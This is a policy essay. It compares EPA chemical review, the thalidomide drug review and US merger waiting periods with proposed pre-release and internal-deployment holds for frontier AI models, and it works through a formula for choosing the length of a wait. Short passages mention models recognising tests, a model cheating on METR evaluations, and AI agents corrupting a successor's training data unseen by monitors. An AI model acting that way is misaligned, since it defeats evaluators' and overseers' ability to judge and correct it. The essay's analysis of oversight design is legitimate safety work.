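Companies were responsible for part of the delay. Of the 427 cases, 55 were waiting for the company to send more information and 81 for it to sign an order, about a third in total. Companies also send new data partway through a review, so staff have to redo finished work. The EPA completed 80 of these repeat assessments in the same six months, compared with 178 first assessments of all kinds. The December 2024 rules include measures to reduce this rework.

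The backlog has hardly changed since. Including applications for exemptions, it stood at 571 cases on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). The American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, counts 416 of 453 new chemicals as past the 90-day limit, including 307 under review for more than a year. The council has an interest in blaming the EPA for the delays, and some of those cases are probably waiting on companies.

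When the GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers, 16 reported delays. Eleven said the review process had harmed relations with customers, and six said it gave an advantage to chemicals already on the market. The sample was too small to represent the industry. The advantage for existing chemicals is also a safety concern, because most of the more than 86,000 chemicals on the EPA's list have never been evaluated for serious risks. When a new chemical would replace a more dangerous old one, a longer review prolongs people's exposure to the old one.

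Companies may also be avoiding the full review. They filed 450 full notices in the 2017 financial year and 192 in 2024. Applications for exemptions, most of them for chemicals made in small quantities, fell less, from 414 to 242, and now outnumber full notices. Some companies may have changed their plans to qualify for an exemption, and others may have dropped new chemicals or made them abroad, but the EPA's figures do not show which.

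### What the required decisions changed

From the change in the law to April 2025, the EPA made findings on 1,801 notices. It allowed 777 of the chemicals and microbes onto the market without restrictions and 1,001 with restrictions. It barred production of the other 23, usually until the company supplied more information, and a court later struck down nine of those orders. Companies withdrew another 466 notices. Before 2016, about 80% of new chemicals went to market with no finding, so requiring a decision substantially changed what companies could do. Most findings led to conditions on how companies could make or use a chemical, and almost none led to a ban.

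The standard for these decisions has been unsteady, however. Of the notices it decided, the EPA cleared 22% without restrictions in the 2018 financial year and 77% in 2019, under the same law. The mix of cases may have changed, but a shift this large in one year suggests that the agency had changed how it judged them. Requiring a decision does not stop an agency under pressure from clearing its backlog by approving more notices.

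People inside the EPA alleged that this kind of pressure was affecting reviews and that the agency was putting the 90-day deadline ahead of safety. Their complaints led to an investigation by the agency's inspector general. Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process* reports that the inspector general found inconsistencies in the review process and concluded that the EPA lacked the resources to ensure the process worked as intended.

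### What carries over to AI models

Like the 1938 drug act, Executive Order 14409 allows release by default, but it is weaker in that its reviewers cannot restart the clock by finding an application incomplete, as Kelsey could.

That power would have mattered for Claude Opus 4.6, which Apollo Research did not have time to assess properly. Under a rule like the one Kelsey used, an official could have told Anthropic that its evidence was incomplete without having to show that the model was dangerous, and Anthropic would have had to wait or supply better evidence. Kelsey's case is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, because nobody at the FDA had specifically predicted the worst harm.

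A rule on public release does not cover the staff and selected partners who use a model beforehand, just as the 1938 act did not cover the more than 1,000 doctors who received thalidomide as Merrell's investigators. Congress responded in 1962 by adding a check before the first human trial. The equivalent for AI would be a check before internal deployment.

The chemical backlog suggests that requiring a decision could delay AI releases too, although an AI regulator would have fewer cases. The EPA receives hundreds of notices a year, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI together have been releasing about one model a month. But delay matters more when products change so quickly. At Anthropic's recent pace, about eight newer models would be waiting by the time one model had spent a year in review.

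The comparison between drugs and AI models is weakest on what reviewers should look for. Before a drug trial, doctors agree on a protocol and on endpoints, the outcomes they will measure, such as how many patients die within a year. They can compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not. The FDA can therefore refuse a drug for missing an endpoint, and the company can see why. AI developers and regulators have no comparable agreement on which results would show that a model is safe. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely depending on how METR treated the model's cheating, and no rule determined which estimate should count. Unlike drugs, some models can also recognise when they are being tested.

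Products also differ in how easily a regulator can correct a mistake. The FDA asked Merrell for the full list of doctors on 11 April 1962, and the company reported its recall complete on 20 July. Anthropic, by contrast, could turn Claude Fable 5 off for every customer at once. A regulator can reasonably decide faster, and on less evidence, about a model that its developer can switch off. This does not apply to a model whose weights are stolen or publicly downloadable, because nobody can recall those copies.

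## US merger review, a fixed wait that an investigation can extend

Mistakes are also hard to correct when two companies merge. Before 1976, American companies often completed mergers before officials had time to study them, and courts were often unwilling to split the companies up afterwards. Since 1978, under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies have had to notify the government of large mergers and wait before completing them. When officials investigate a merger, the rule is both completion-gated and time-gated, because the wait lasts until the companies have supplied the requested information and a further fixed period has passed.

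### The steps

Two agencies share the work, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department, and only one of them investigates any given merger. From February 2025 the duty to notify generally applied to deals worth more than $126.4 million. The U.S. Code sets out the calendar:

1. The clock starts when the agencies receive a completed notification from both companies, or an incomplete one with written reasons for the gaps.
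2. The companies cannot complete the deal for 30 days, or 15 days if the buyer is making a cash offer directly to shareholders. The agencies may end this wait early.
3. Before the wait runs out, the investigating agency may demand more documents and data, in what lawyers call a second request. The companies then have to wait until 30 days after both have substantially complied.
4. When the wait ends, the companies may merge unless the agency has gone to court to stop them.

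The act is therefore a 30-day time gate for most deals. An investigation adds a completion gate, which requires the companies to deliver information, and a second time gate. The agency doesn't have to finish its review or approve anything before the deal closes. If it is still undecided on the last day, it has to sue or let the deal go ahead. It can still challenge the merger later, because the law does not treat its silence as approval.

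The second 30-day wait begins only after the companies have answered the reviewers' request for information, so stalling delays the deal without reducing the time reviewers have.

### How many deals the agencies investigate

The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 2,006 reported deals in the year to September 2025. The agencies had the power to issue a second request in 1,944 of them.

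| Outcome | Deals | Share of 1,944 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies ended the wait early | 265 | 13.6% |
| One agency opened an initial investigation | 189 | 9.7% |
| Agency issued a second request | 41 | 2.1% |
| Agency sued, settled, or had the deal changed or dropped | 16 | 0.8% |

The last row includes some deals from earlier years. The agencies call permission to open an initial investigation "clearance", so a "cleared" deal in their statistics is one they looked at more closely. Large deals received the most scrutiny. The agencies issued second requests for four of the 19 deals worth over $10 billion, and for none of the 195 worth between $200 million and $300 million.

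Ending the waiting period early spares harmless deals an unnecessary delay, but only if officials are willing to do it. They used to grant between 73% and 81% of requests for early termination, according to American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026). They suspended early termination in February 2021 and granted eight of 2,983 requests over the next three full fiscal years. They resumed it in February 2025 and granted 29% of that year's requests, a figure that includes the months before they resumed.

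### One merger through the calendar

On 26 June 2023 the insurer UnitedHealth agreed to buy Amedisys, which provides nursing and hospice care at home, for about $3.3 billion, according to a Justice Department court filing (2025). The dates below also come from two law firms' accounts, Skadden's *DOJ Secures a $1.1 Million Fine From Amedisys for Deficient Second Request* (2025) and Davis Polk's *DOJ announces $1.1 million penalty for false second request certification*.

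| Date | Days since filing | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | 0 | Both companies file |
| 4 August 2023 | 30 | The Justice Department issues second requests |
| 18 December 2023 | 166 | Amedisys certifies that it has substantially complied |
| 17 January 2024 | 196 | The second wait would have ended, had both companies fully complied by 18 December |
| Late August 2024 | About 418 | Amedisys certifies compliance again |
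| 12 November 2024 | 496 | The department and four states sue to block the deal |
| 7 August 2025 | 764 | The department announces a settlement |
| 14 August 2025 | 771 | The companies complete the merger |

Amedisys had produced about 2.3 million documents by its first certification, and the department alleged that the company knew the production was incomplete. Amedisys had not handed over any paper documents, including its former chief executive's handwritten notes, or the text messages of more than half the people whose files it had to search. It later produced more than 2.5 million further documents. In one of the text messages, an executive described UnitedHealth as "locking up" the home health and hospice market in many places.

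About half of the 771 days passed between the second request and the second certification, although investigators could work on the case during that time. The November lawsuit came about 11 weeks after the second certification, well over 30 days, so either the companies had agreed to wait longer or UnitedHealth had finished its own response later.

As a result of the review, the companies agreed to sell 164 home health and hospice locations in 19 states. Amedisys also paid a $1.1 million penalty for the false certification, about 8% of the $13 million maximum and 0.03% of the value of the deal. That is a small penalty for a company hoping to start the waiting period early, although correcting its response also delayed Amedisys by eight months.

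### How both sides manage the clock

Near the end of the first 30 days, the agency may still have a question that it could settle in a few more weeks. It can extend the first wait only by issuing a second request, so the companies may withdraw their notification and refile it, which gives the agency a new 30 days. FTC staff say this sometimes makes a second request unnecessary and at least helps to narrow it. Companies that withdraw before receiving a second request can refile once without paying a new fee.

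A company that files on day 0, withdraws on day 29 and refiles the next day gives the agency until day 60 to decide. If a second request would add nine months, or about 270 days, the extra 30 days save time on average only if they lower the chance of a second request by more than 11 percentage points. Avoiding a second request can also save the company millions of dollars in legal fees. The company chooses whether to withdraw and refile, knowing that the agency may otherwise issue a second request. In the thalidomide review, by contrast, Frances Kelsey could restart the clock herself.

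After a second request, the agency and the merging companies usually negotiate a timing agreement, in which the companies promise to wait longer than the law requires before merging. By law only a court can extend the second wait beyond 30 days, so the agency depends on this promise for more time. In its 2022 model agreement, the Justice Department asked for 90 days after the companies comply with the request. In its July 2026 model, it asks for 60 days, plus 14 days' notice before the companies complete the deal, according to Steptoe's *A First and a Half Request* (2026). In return, companies can negotiate limits on whose files they must search and how many witnesses the department may question.

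The 2026 model also offers a shorter route. The companies first hand over the documents that the department thinks could decide the case. Once both companies have finished their part, senior officials meet them within 21 days, and within another 14 days the department says whether it will close the investigation, narrow its request or continue.

The agency and the company can also disagree about whether the company has "substantially complied". The agency can reject a response as deficient, and the company can then supply more, negotiate or appeal to a senior official who is not responsible for the case. If the agency shows in court that the company has not complied, the judge must extend the wait until it complies. Skadden describes two earlier cases in which the FTC sued over incomplete responses. Both ended in a settlement or an abandoned deal before any ruling on the merits, so companies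 have little case law to guide them.

*After Responding to the Second Request*, a chapter in a guide for antitrust lawyers, warns that agency staff may judge compliance more strictly when companies keep them under time pressure. An agency that is short of time can gain some by finding a response deficient, and a company in a hurry can try to certify compliance too soon.

Some companies try to avoid the wait altogether. In 2024 Edwards Lifesciences bought the heart-valve maker JC Medical for $115 million, just under the $119.5 million filing threshold at the time, and agreed to invest another $25 million in the seller. The FTC treated the two payments as one deal that Edwards should have reported. *Recent Significant Federal Merger Enforcement Developments* (Bensur, Diessel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Edwards and the seller paid $12 million, the largest penalty ever for failing to file.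 Edwards was also negotiating to buy JC Medical's only competitor, and had worried that a review would delay the JC Medical purchase.

### How long investigated deals take

The two statutory waits add up to 60 days, but investigations take far longer. Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* and *DAMITT Q1 2026* (2026) give the length of what the law firm calls significant merger investigations. Akin's *Agency Time Report Volume 6* (2026) gives a separate figure for outcomes that the agencies announced.

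| Period | Measure | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Median (Dechert) | 9.1 months |
| 2024 | Median (Dechert) | 11.0 months |
| 2025 | Median (Dechert) | 11.6 months |
| 2025 | Average (Dechert) | 12.3 months |
| First quarter of 2026 | Average (Dechert) | 10.8 months |
| First half of 2026 | Average (Akin) | 9.9 months |

The statutory waits account for less than half of this time. King & Spalding (2026), another law firm, estimates that full compliance takes three to six months or more. The first 30 days and a 60-day timing agreement bring the total to six to nine months, before any settlement negotiations.

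Akin notes that the agencies publicise the outcomes of relatively few second requests. If the unannounced investigations are mostly the easier ones, Akin's average overstates the typical length. The recent fall may reflect quicker work or a greater readiness to settle. Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the agencies reached seven settlements and filed no new challenges in the first half of 2026.

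### What an AI rule could borrow

A short default wait would let reviewers clear a minor model update in 30 days or less and spend their time on models that worry them. Merger officials can work this way because about 98% of reported deals need no second request. A regulator of frontier models might have serious questions about most models it reviewed, in which case it would extend the wait much more often.

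The second request also gives companies a list of what they must submit to end the hold. The administration published no such list when it held back Anthropic and OpenAI models in June 2026. But merger law does not require the agency to state its concern or show evidence for it. An AI rule could go further by requiring reviewers to name the danger, such as attacks on industrial controllers, and the evidence that would resolve their doubts. The Justice Department's new process moves in this direction by starting with the documents most likely to settle the case.

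Starting the clock only when a filing is complete would stop a developer from using up the wait with a nearly empty file. The rule would then need a definition of "complete". In February 2025 the agencies introduced a longer merger form because they considered the existing one, which was almost 50 years old, insufficient. A federal court struck down the new form a year later, and the agencies went back to accepting the old one while they appealed. An AI filing could include the fingerprint of the checkpoint, the developer's test results and its records of incidents. An executive could certify that the filing was complete, with a daily penalty large enough to matter to a company racing its competitors.

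Merger law also restricts what companies do privately during the wait. Three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million after the FTC alleged that the buyer's side had taken over much of the target's daily business before the deal closed. annawang's proposed ban on using a new checkpoint for anything except safety testing would be a similar restriction for AI.

### Where the comparison fails

To block a merger, either agency has to persuade a judge that the deal may substantially lessen competition. It can lose, as the FTC did after suing in March 2025 to stop the purchase of the medical coatings maker Surmodics. The threat of a lawsuit still gives the agencies a lot of influence. Only five of their 18 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2025 began as contested lawsuits. In the others, the companies settled, restructured the deal or gave it up.

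That threat is credible partly because judges can apply a legal standard that dates from 1914. No comparable law tells a judge how dangerous an AI model must be before the government can stop its release. Putting the burden of proof on the agency would also favour release when the evidence is unclear. For example, Apollo Research found that its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 were evidence neither for nor against the model's alignment, which would have given a government lawyer little to show a judge.

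Courts are slow as well. The trial over Amedisys was due to begin more than 11 months after the lawsuit. Companies may agree to hold off while a judge decides, but this can be expensive. In July 2026 Paramount promised not to complete its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery while a court hears a challenge from several states, a wait that could last until June 2027. According to Bensur and colleagues, Paramount owes Warner Bros. Discovery's shareholders $650 million for every quarter of delay from October.

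Most of the documents in a merger review exist before the agency asks for them, so a company can finish by handing over what it has. Amedisys's failures could be detected because the notes and messages it had not handed over existed. But much of the evidence about an AI model exists only after someone has tested the model, so a developer that had run no tests could truthfully say within a day that it had handed over everything.

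Some evidence about AI resembles merger documents. Developers hold monitoring logs, incident reports and staff messages about a model's behaviour, and an auditor could check whether a developer had supplied all of them. If reviewers used a second request to ask for new tests, they would have to specify how much work counts as compliance, such as 100 hours of attacks on the safeguards by a named outside team. Otherwise, the developer could stop after a day, or the reviewers could keep asking for more indefinitely.

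## Rules that combine a minimum wait with a required result

A combined rule sets both a minimum testing period and a required result. The minimum period prevents a developer that wants to finish quickly from stopping after a day, and the required result tells reviewers when to stop asking for more evidence. Anthropic is loosely applying such a rule to its next model, and critics of its policies have proposed others.

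### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Anthropic planned to start pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model in November 2026 but postponed it by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

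Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next frontier Claude model for at least six weeks, and Amodei must also be satisfied with the company's progress by January. Staff cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so they have to work on the company's security and training methods. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic is moving technical staff to this work from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models).

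Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the January run can probably use better methods than a November run would have. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close between the leading American companies. Both can be right, because Anthropic can lose much of its lead even if dangerous AI arrives at nearly the same time. The delay's value therefore depends mostly on what Anthropic finishes before January.

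One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be moving its computing power to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that faking a pause would throw away the company's credibility for a small gain, and that an employee would probably expose it. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic had not published its original schedule.

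After the pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in the year, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. He also wanted companies to use the extra time to build serious preventative controls, which he thought were still missing.

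### Ninety days of public use

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) supports Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days but would also bar a company from using a model to build its successor until the model had been in public use for at least 90 days.

Patel wants companies to build filters and monitors before releasing a newly trained model. The public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research so that foreign rivals could not benefit during the 90 days. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable was also available to the public.

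He argues that a company that doesn't trust a model enough to release it to the public has even less reason to let it build a more powerful one. If its monitors cannot catch the model helping someone make a biological weapon, they probably cannot catch a group of AI agents corrupting the next model's training data. In his view, a company must solve every problem blocking public release before it can safely use the model to build its successor.

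Patel also expects companies to stop releasing their best models unless a rule requires it. A release takes work on filters, user interfaces and legal questions, which slows the company's research. It may also provoke a public backlash if each new model threatens more jobs. Income from customers matters less to a company that expects far more from reaching superintelligence first. He cites a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness, according to which Anthropic itself accounted for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year.

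In *Dwarkesh on public model release*, AdamYedidia (2026) found most of this convincing but doubted that 90 trouble-free days in public would be strong evidence that a model was safe for AI research. Patel's own exception adds to the doubt, because if the public version refuses advanced AI research, the 90 days produce no evidence about how the model behaves when doing it. A model that recognises tests may also behave well with ordinary customers but differently when it can shape its successor.

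Patel's claim that the problems of public release are a subset of those of internal use is not quite right either. A filter against biological weapons protects the public from malicious users, but a company's AI researchers rarely need one. A well-aligned model with a weak filter could therefore be dangerous to sell but fairly safe to use for research. The rule would still hold it back, which is a drawback unless the aim is partly to slow research, as it is for Patel.

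Anthropic released Fable 5 on day 105 of its internal use of Mythos. Under Patel's rule, its AI researchers would have had to wait another 90 days, until day 195, to use Mythos. The government's export controls made Fable 5 unavailable to the public for 18 days in June. If those days did not count towards the 90, officials could stop a company's internal research by suspending its public product.

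Because the 90 days start at release, each day a company saves on its public safeguards brings its research forward by a day. The rule therefore gives the company a new reason to rush those safeguards, and Patel lets the company set the standard they must meet.

### Blocking internal use on a risk assessment

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has proposed blocking internal use on the basis of risk assessments. Amodei's outline for a law includes a similar power. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The government would have to follow a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Together with the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before AI research, this would amount to a combined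 rule on internal deployment.

The argument for assessing risk directly is that it rewards safety work. Under a fixed 60-day wait, a company with excellent monitoring waits as long as one with none. If the wait depends on risk, the first company can release its model sooner. According to Johnson, this is why Amodei is more enthusiastic about blocking unsafe models than about limiting research computing.

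Lifland and colleagues described a detailed version in August. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would set a ceiling, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. To stay under the ceiling, a company might choose a safer training method that was ten times less efficient. Risk would still build up over time, so a company that stayed at exactly 1% for 18 months would run a total risk of about 17%.

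They called this the ideal regime if governments could carry it out well, but ranked it last in order of adoption because it needs the most preparation. Risk assessment is subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could abuse it more easily than it could abuse a simple rule. Lifland now disagrees with Amodei and thinks limits on research computing are more promising. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

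### How a minimum wait changes the reward for haste

Suppose, as before, that a thorough test programme takes 40 days, a shallow one takes 5, and the rule accepts either as complete. A combined rule could allow release on day 30 or when testing finishes, whichever is later. Alternatively, it could start the 30 days only when testing finishes, as American merger law starts its second wait only after companies have answered a second request for information.

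| Rule | Release after thorough tests | Release after shallow tests | Days saved by cutting tests | Release with no tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion gate | Day 40 | Day 5 | 35 | Barred |
| Time gate, 30 days | Day 40 | Day 30 | 10 | Day 30 |
| Later of day 30 and completion | Day 40 | Day 30 | 10 | Barred |
| Completion, then 30 days | Day 70 | Day 35 | 35 | Barred |

Under a completion gate alone, a developer that cuts its tests from 40 days to 5 days can release 35 days sooner. If it must also wait until day 30, it gains only 10 days. If each day's lead is worth $10 million, the value of releasing early falls from $350 million to $100 million, not counting savings on testers and computing power. A 40-day minimum wait would eliminate the gain from earlier release.

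Starting the 30 days after testing gives developers a reason to shorten the tests, because every day cut from them brings the release forward by a day. However, reviewers always get 30 days with the finished results. A legislature that wants to remove that incentive and still give reviewers time could keep the single 30-day minimum and give reviewers access to the model and the results from day 0.

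The minimum wait doesn't make the tests good, and requiring a pass helps only if a dangerous model can fail the 5-day programme. A rule could do more by letting outside testers keep working until day 30 and requiring that every serious flaw known by then has been fixed. The developer could then stop its own tests early without ending anyone else's.

### A way to choose the number

People who object to fixed waits ask why a rule should require 30 days rather than 20 or 60. A simple calculation can give an answer, provided that they agree on four quantities:

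- p, the chance that the model has a serious flaw.
- L, the loss if the developer releases the model with the flaw.
- r, the rate at which testers find the flaw, per day.
- c, the cost of each day's delay.

If every day offers the same chance of finding the flaw, the chance that testers still haven't found it after T days is e^(−rT). Assume also that the developer fixes every flaw found, at no extra cost. The expected total cost of waiting T days is then

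pLe^(−rT) + cT.

The first part is the expected loss from a flaw that testers missed, which shrinks as testing goes on. The second part is the cost of delay, which grows. Another day is worthwhile as long as it cuts the expected loss by more than c. The two are equal, and the total is lowest, at

T = ln(rpL/c)/r,

provided that rpL is greater than c. Otherwise even the first day of testing costs more than it saves, and the best wait is zero.

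Suppose a model has a 2% chance of a flaw that would cause $50 billion of damage, so pL is $1 billion. Delay costs $10 million a day, so pL/c is 100, and testers find the flaw at a rate of 5% a day. The first day of testing cuts the expected loss by about $50 million. By day 32 the remaining expected loss is about $200 million, and testing should stop because another day would cut that loss by only about $10 million, the same as the cost of the delay.

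| Wait | Expected loss from a missed flaw | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 million | $0 | $1,000 million |
| 14 days | $497 million | $140 million | $637 million |
| 30 days | $223 million | $300 million | $523 million |
| 32 days | $202 million | $320 million | $522 million |
| 60 days | $50 million | $600 million | $650 million |
| 90 days | $11 million | $900 million | $911 million |

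Choosing 30 days instead of 32 makes almost no difference. Any wait between 20 and 48 days is at most 10% worse than the best one, so a legislature loses little by rounding to a convenient number. Waits of 14 or 90 days are considerably worse, and people who disagree that widely about the wait probably disagree about the four quantities.

The best wait changes with the inputs as follows, with delay still costing $10 million a day:

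| Expected loss with no testing (pL) | Testers find 1% a day | Testers find 5% a day | Testers find 20% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 0 days | 18 days | 12 days |
| $1 billion | 0 days | 32 days | 15 days |
| $2 billion | 69 days | 46 days | 18 days |
| $10 billion | 230 days | 78 days | 26 days |

At a given detection rate, each doubling of the loss adds the same number of days to the wait. At 5%, it adds 14 days. A far more dangerous model therefore needs a longer wait, but not a proportionally longer one.

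The zeros in the table mean that testing is too slow to be worth the delay if the developer will release the model anyway. They don't mean that the model is safe. With an expected loss of $1 billion and a 1% detection rate, better tests would help much more than a longer wait. Not releasing the model might be better still, but the formula doesn't include that choice.

For any given pL and c, the longest wait the formula can justify is pL/(ec), where e is about 2.72, whatever the rate of detection. In the main example, this is about 37 days. A 90-day wait is justified on these grounds only if releasing the model untested would do at least as much expected harm as 245 days of delay. With a 2% chance of a flaw and delay costing $10 million a day, the possible loss would have to be at least about $122 billion. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes hundreds of billions of dollars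 in damage, covers losses of that size.

The formula also shows why a company might not choose the wait that is best for society. If Anthropic or OpenAI expected to bear only a tenth of the loss, its own pL would be $100 million. The first day of testing would then save it about $5 million and cost it $10 million, so it would prefer not to test at all.

### What remains guesswork

Testers can estimate r for some kinds of flaw. Trajectory Labs had about one success per 100 hours of work against Claude Opus 5. At that rate, r = 0.08 for one person working eight-hour days, and the best wait in the main example is 26 days. With five people, r = 0.4 and the best wait is nine days.

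A company's accounts would help estimate c, although they would not include what customers lose by going without the model. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate p and L for a new frontier model. If two experts' estimates of L differ by a factor of ten, the best waits based on those estimates differ by 46 days at a 5% detection rate.

That uncertainty favours a longer minimum. Suppose lawmakers must choose between 32 days, which is best if pL is $1 billion, and 78 days, which is best if pL is $10 billion. Choosing 32 days when pL is $10 billion loses about $1.3 billion more than necessary, while choosing 78 days when pL is $1 billion loses about $280 million more than necessary. Lawmakers should therefore choose 78 days unless they think the $1 billion figure is nearly five times as likely as the $10 billion figure.

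In Gan's model, the regulator sets limits on how much service customers may lose and how long any new capability may be delayed, then looks for the lowest risk within those limits. The regulator therefore doesn't have to put a value on avoiding a catastrophe. Someone still has to choose the limits, but politicians may find it easier to agree on a tolerable delay than on that value.

The assumption that testing continues at the same rate also matters. Claude Mythos Preview's worst behaviour appeared in long sessions of real use that Anthropic's tests had not imitated. If the tests miss one in ten serious flaws no matter how long they run, the expected loss in the main example never falls below $100 million. Only a new kind of test would reduce it further. Apollo Research concluded the same about Claude Opus 4.6.

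### Why the wait needs the required result

In the formula, the developer fixes every flaw found. If it fixes only half of them, the total cost of a 30-day wait rises from $523 million to $912 million, barely less than the cost of releasing the model untested. A required result prevents this by holding the model back until the developer has made the repairs. The repairs also take time, so the hold would often last longer than the minimum.

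A hurried developer that tests for five days and releases on day 5 has a total cost of $829 million. If a rule makes it wait until day 30 and it does no more testing, the extra 25 days add $250 million and the developer finds no new problems. The total rises to $1,079 million, which is more than the cost of releasing the model untested on day 0.

If a hurried developer tests for the whole 30-day minimum wait, the total cost falls to $523 million. On these numbers, the rule lowers the average cost only if more than about 45% of hurried developers do this. Many might, since extra testing during the wait no longer delays the release, but nobody has measured how many.

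This calculation leaves out what other people do while the developer waits. Anthropic's partners, for example, used the hold on Mythos to find flaws before attackers had a similar tool. If such preparation cuts the possible loss by 2% a day, a wait of 25 idle days lowers the hurried developer's total cost from $755 million to $727 million. Under the same assumption, the best wait is 37 days instead of zero even if testers find flaws at only 1% a day.

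Outsiders can prepare only if they have access to the model or a detailed warning about it. During a secret 30-day wait, operating system maintainers would have no reason to look for the flaws the model can exploit. A rule meant to give outsiders time to prepare could require the developer to brief the people at risk on day 0, or give them the model, as Anthropic did with selected partners.

The formula also treats delay as a loss, but Amodei's wait before internal use is meant to slow research by AI systems. If slower research is a benefit, c is smaller and the best wait is longer. If that benefit exceeds the losses from delay, c is negative and the formula gives no end date. People who want to stop frontier development hold roughly this position, so disagreeing with them about the right number of days means disagreeing about c.

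### Other ways to set the minimum

A regulator could base the minimum on the longest test it considers necessary. Extra staff can run more tests at once, but they cannot shorten a test of how a model behaves during a seven-day task. If the first run fails and the repair takes three days, repeating the test brings the minimum to 17 days. The EU code's figure of 20 business days is close to this approach because it describes how long most evaluations should take.

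An engineer can check the reasoning behind a number like 17 without estimating how much harm a catastrophe would do. But the developer has an interest in calling long tests unnecessary, so someone else should decide which tests are on the list. The method also works poorly when nobody has yet invented the test that matters.

Another option is a wait that lengthens with capability, such as annawang's schedule, which rises from 10 days to 90. In the formula, at a 5% detection rate, lengthening the best wait by 80 days corresponds to an expected loss about 55 times as large. annawang's reason for the longer wait is that flaws become harder to find. With pL/c at 100, however, the best wait rises to at most 37 days as flaws become harder to find, and then shortens. A best wait of 90 days requires more dangerous models as well as flaws that are harder to find.

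Such a schedule needs a measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed perplexity but acknowledged that it is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements made after pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that companies could game the measure, because a model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was.

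A third approach is to set a minimum wait that reviewers can extend if they find a problem, as the agency in Amodei's proposal could. This lets them respond to findings that lawmakers couldn't know in advance. For example, a serious flaw found on day 10 suggests that there may be others. But if each flaw lengthens the wait, the developer has a reason to stop looking. Outside testers should therefore do much of the searching, and an extension should end once they have confirmed the repair and searched for similar flaws.

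### The case for a line that is easy to check

Another defence of fixed periods is that they are easier to enforce, even though the number is partly arbitrary. Any threshold treats nearly identical cases differently, as a speed limit does for drivers at 50 and 51 km/h. Lawmakers accept this because a police officer can measure speed far more easily than careful driving. A judge can likewise tell whether 30 days have passed but would struggle to decide whether a safety case is convincing.

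Larsen and colleagues think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case because it is a concrete measurement. A date is even more concrete. Companies can plan around it, and officials cannot quietly shorten the wait to favour one company, as they could quietly relax an unpublished standard.

This defence works better against objections to small differences than large ones. It is not a serious objection that a 30-day limit could have been 32 days, but the choice of 30 over 90 needs a reason. The White House's 30-day limit came from bargaining over what companies would accept, though it might still be close to the best number for some models. If a legislature published its estimates of p, L, r and c, critics could challenge them and a later legislature could revise them when testing improved.

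Adding a required result to a minimum wait limits the harm from choosing the wrong minimum. If the minimum is too short, a model that fails is still held back, provided that the tests can detect the problem. If it is too long, the only harm is the extra days of delay. However, someone must again make a contested judgment about whether the model passed, though a lenient reviewer can no longer release it before the minimum wait ends.

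A minimum wait does not stop a hostile reviewer from holding a model indefinitely. A separate provision could require reviewers who extend a hold past a set day to publish which result is missing, and let the developer challenge the extension in court. The reviewers could withhold technical details that would help attackers, but they would have to name the test and the standard the model had failed to meet.
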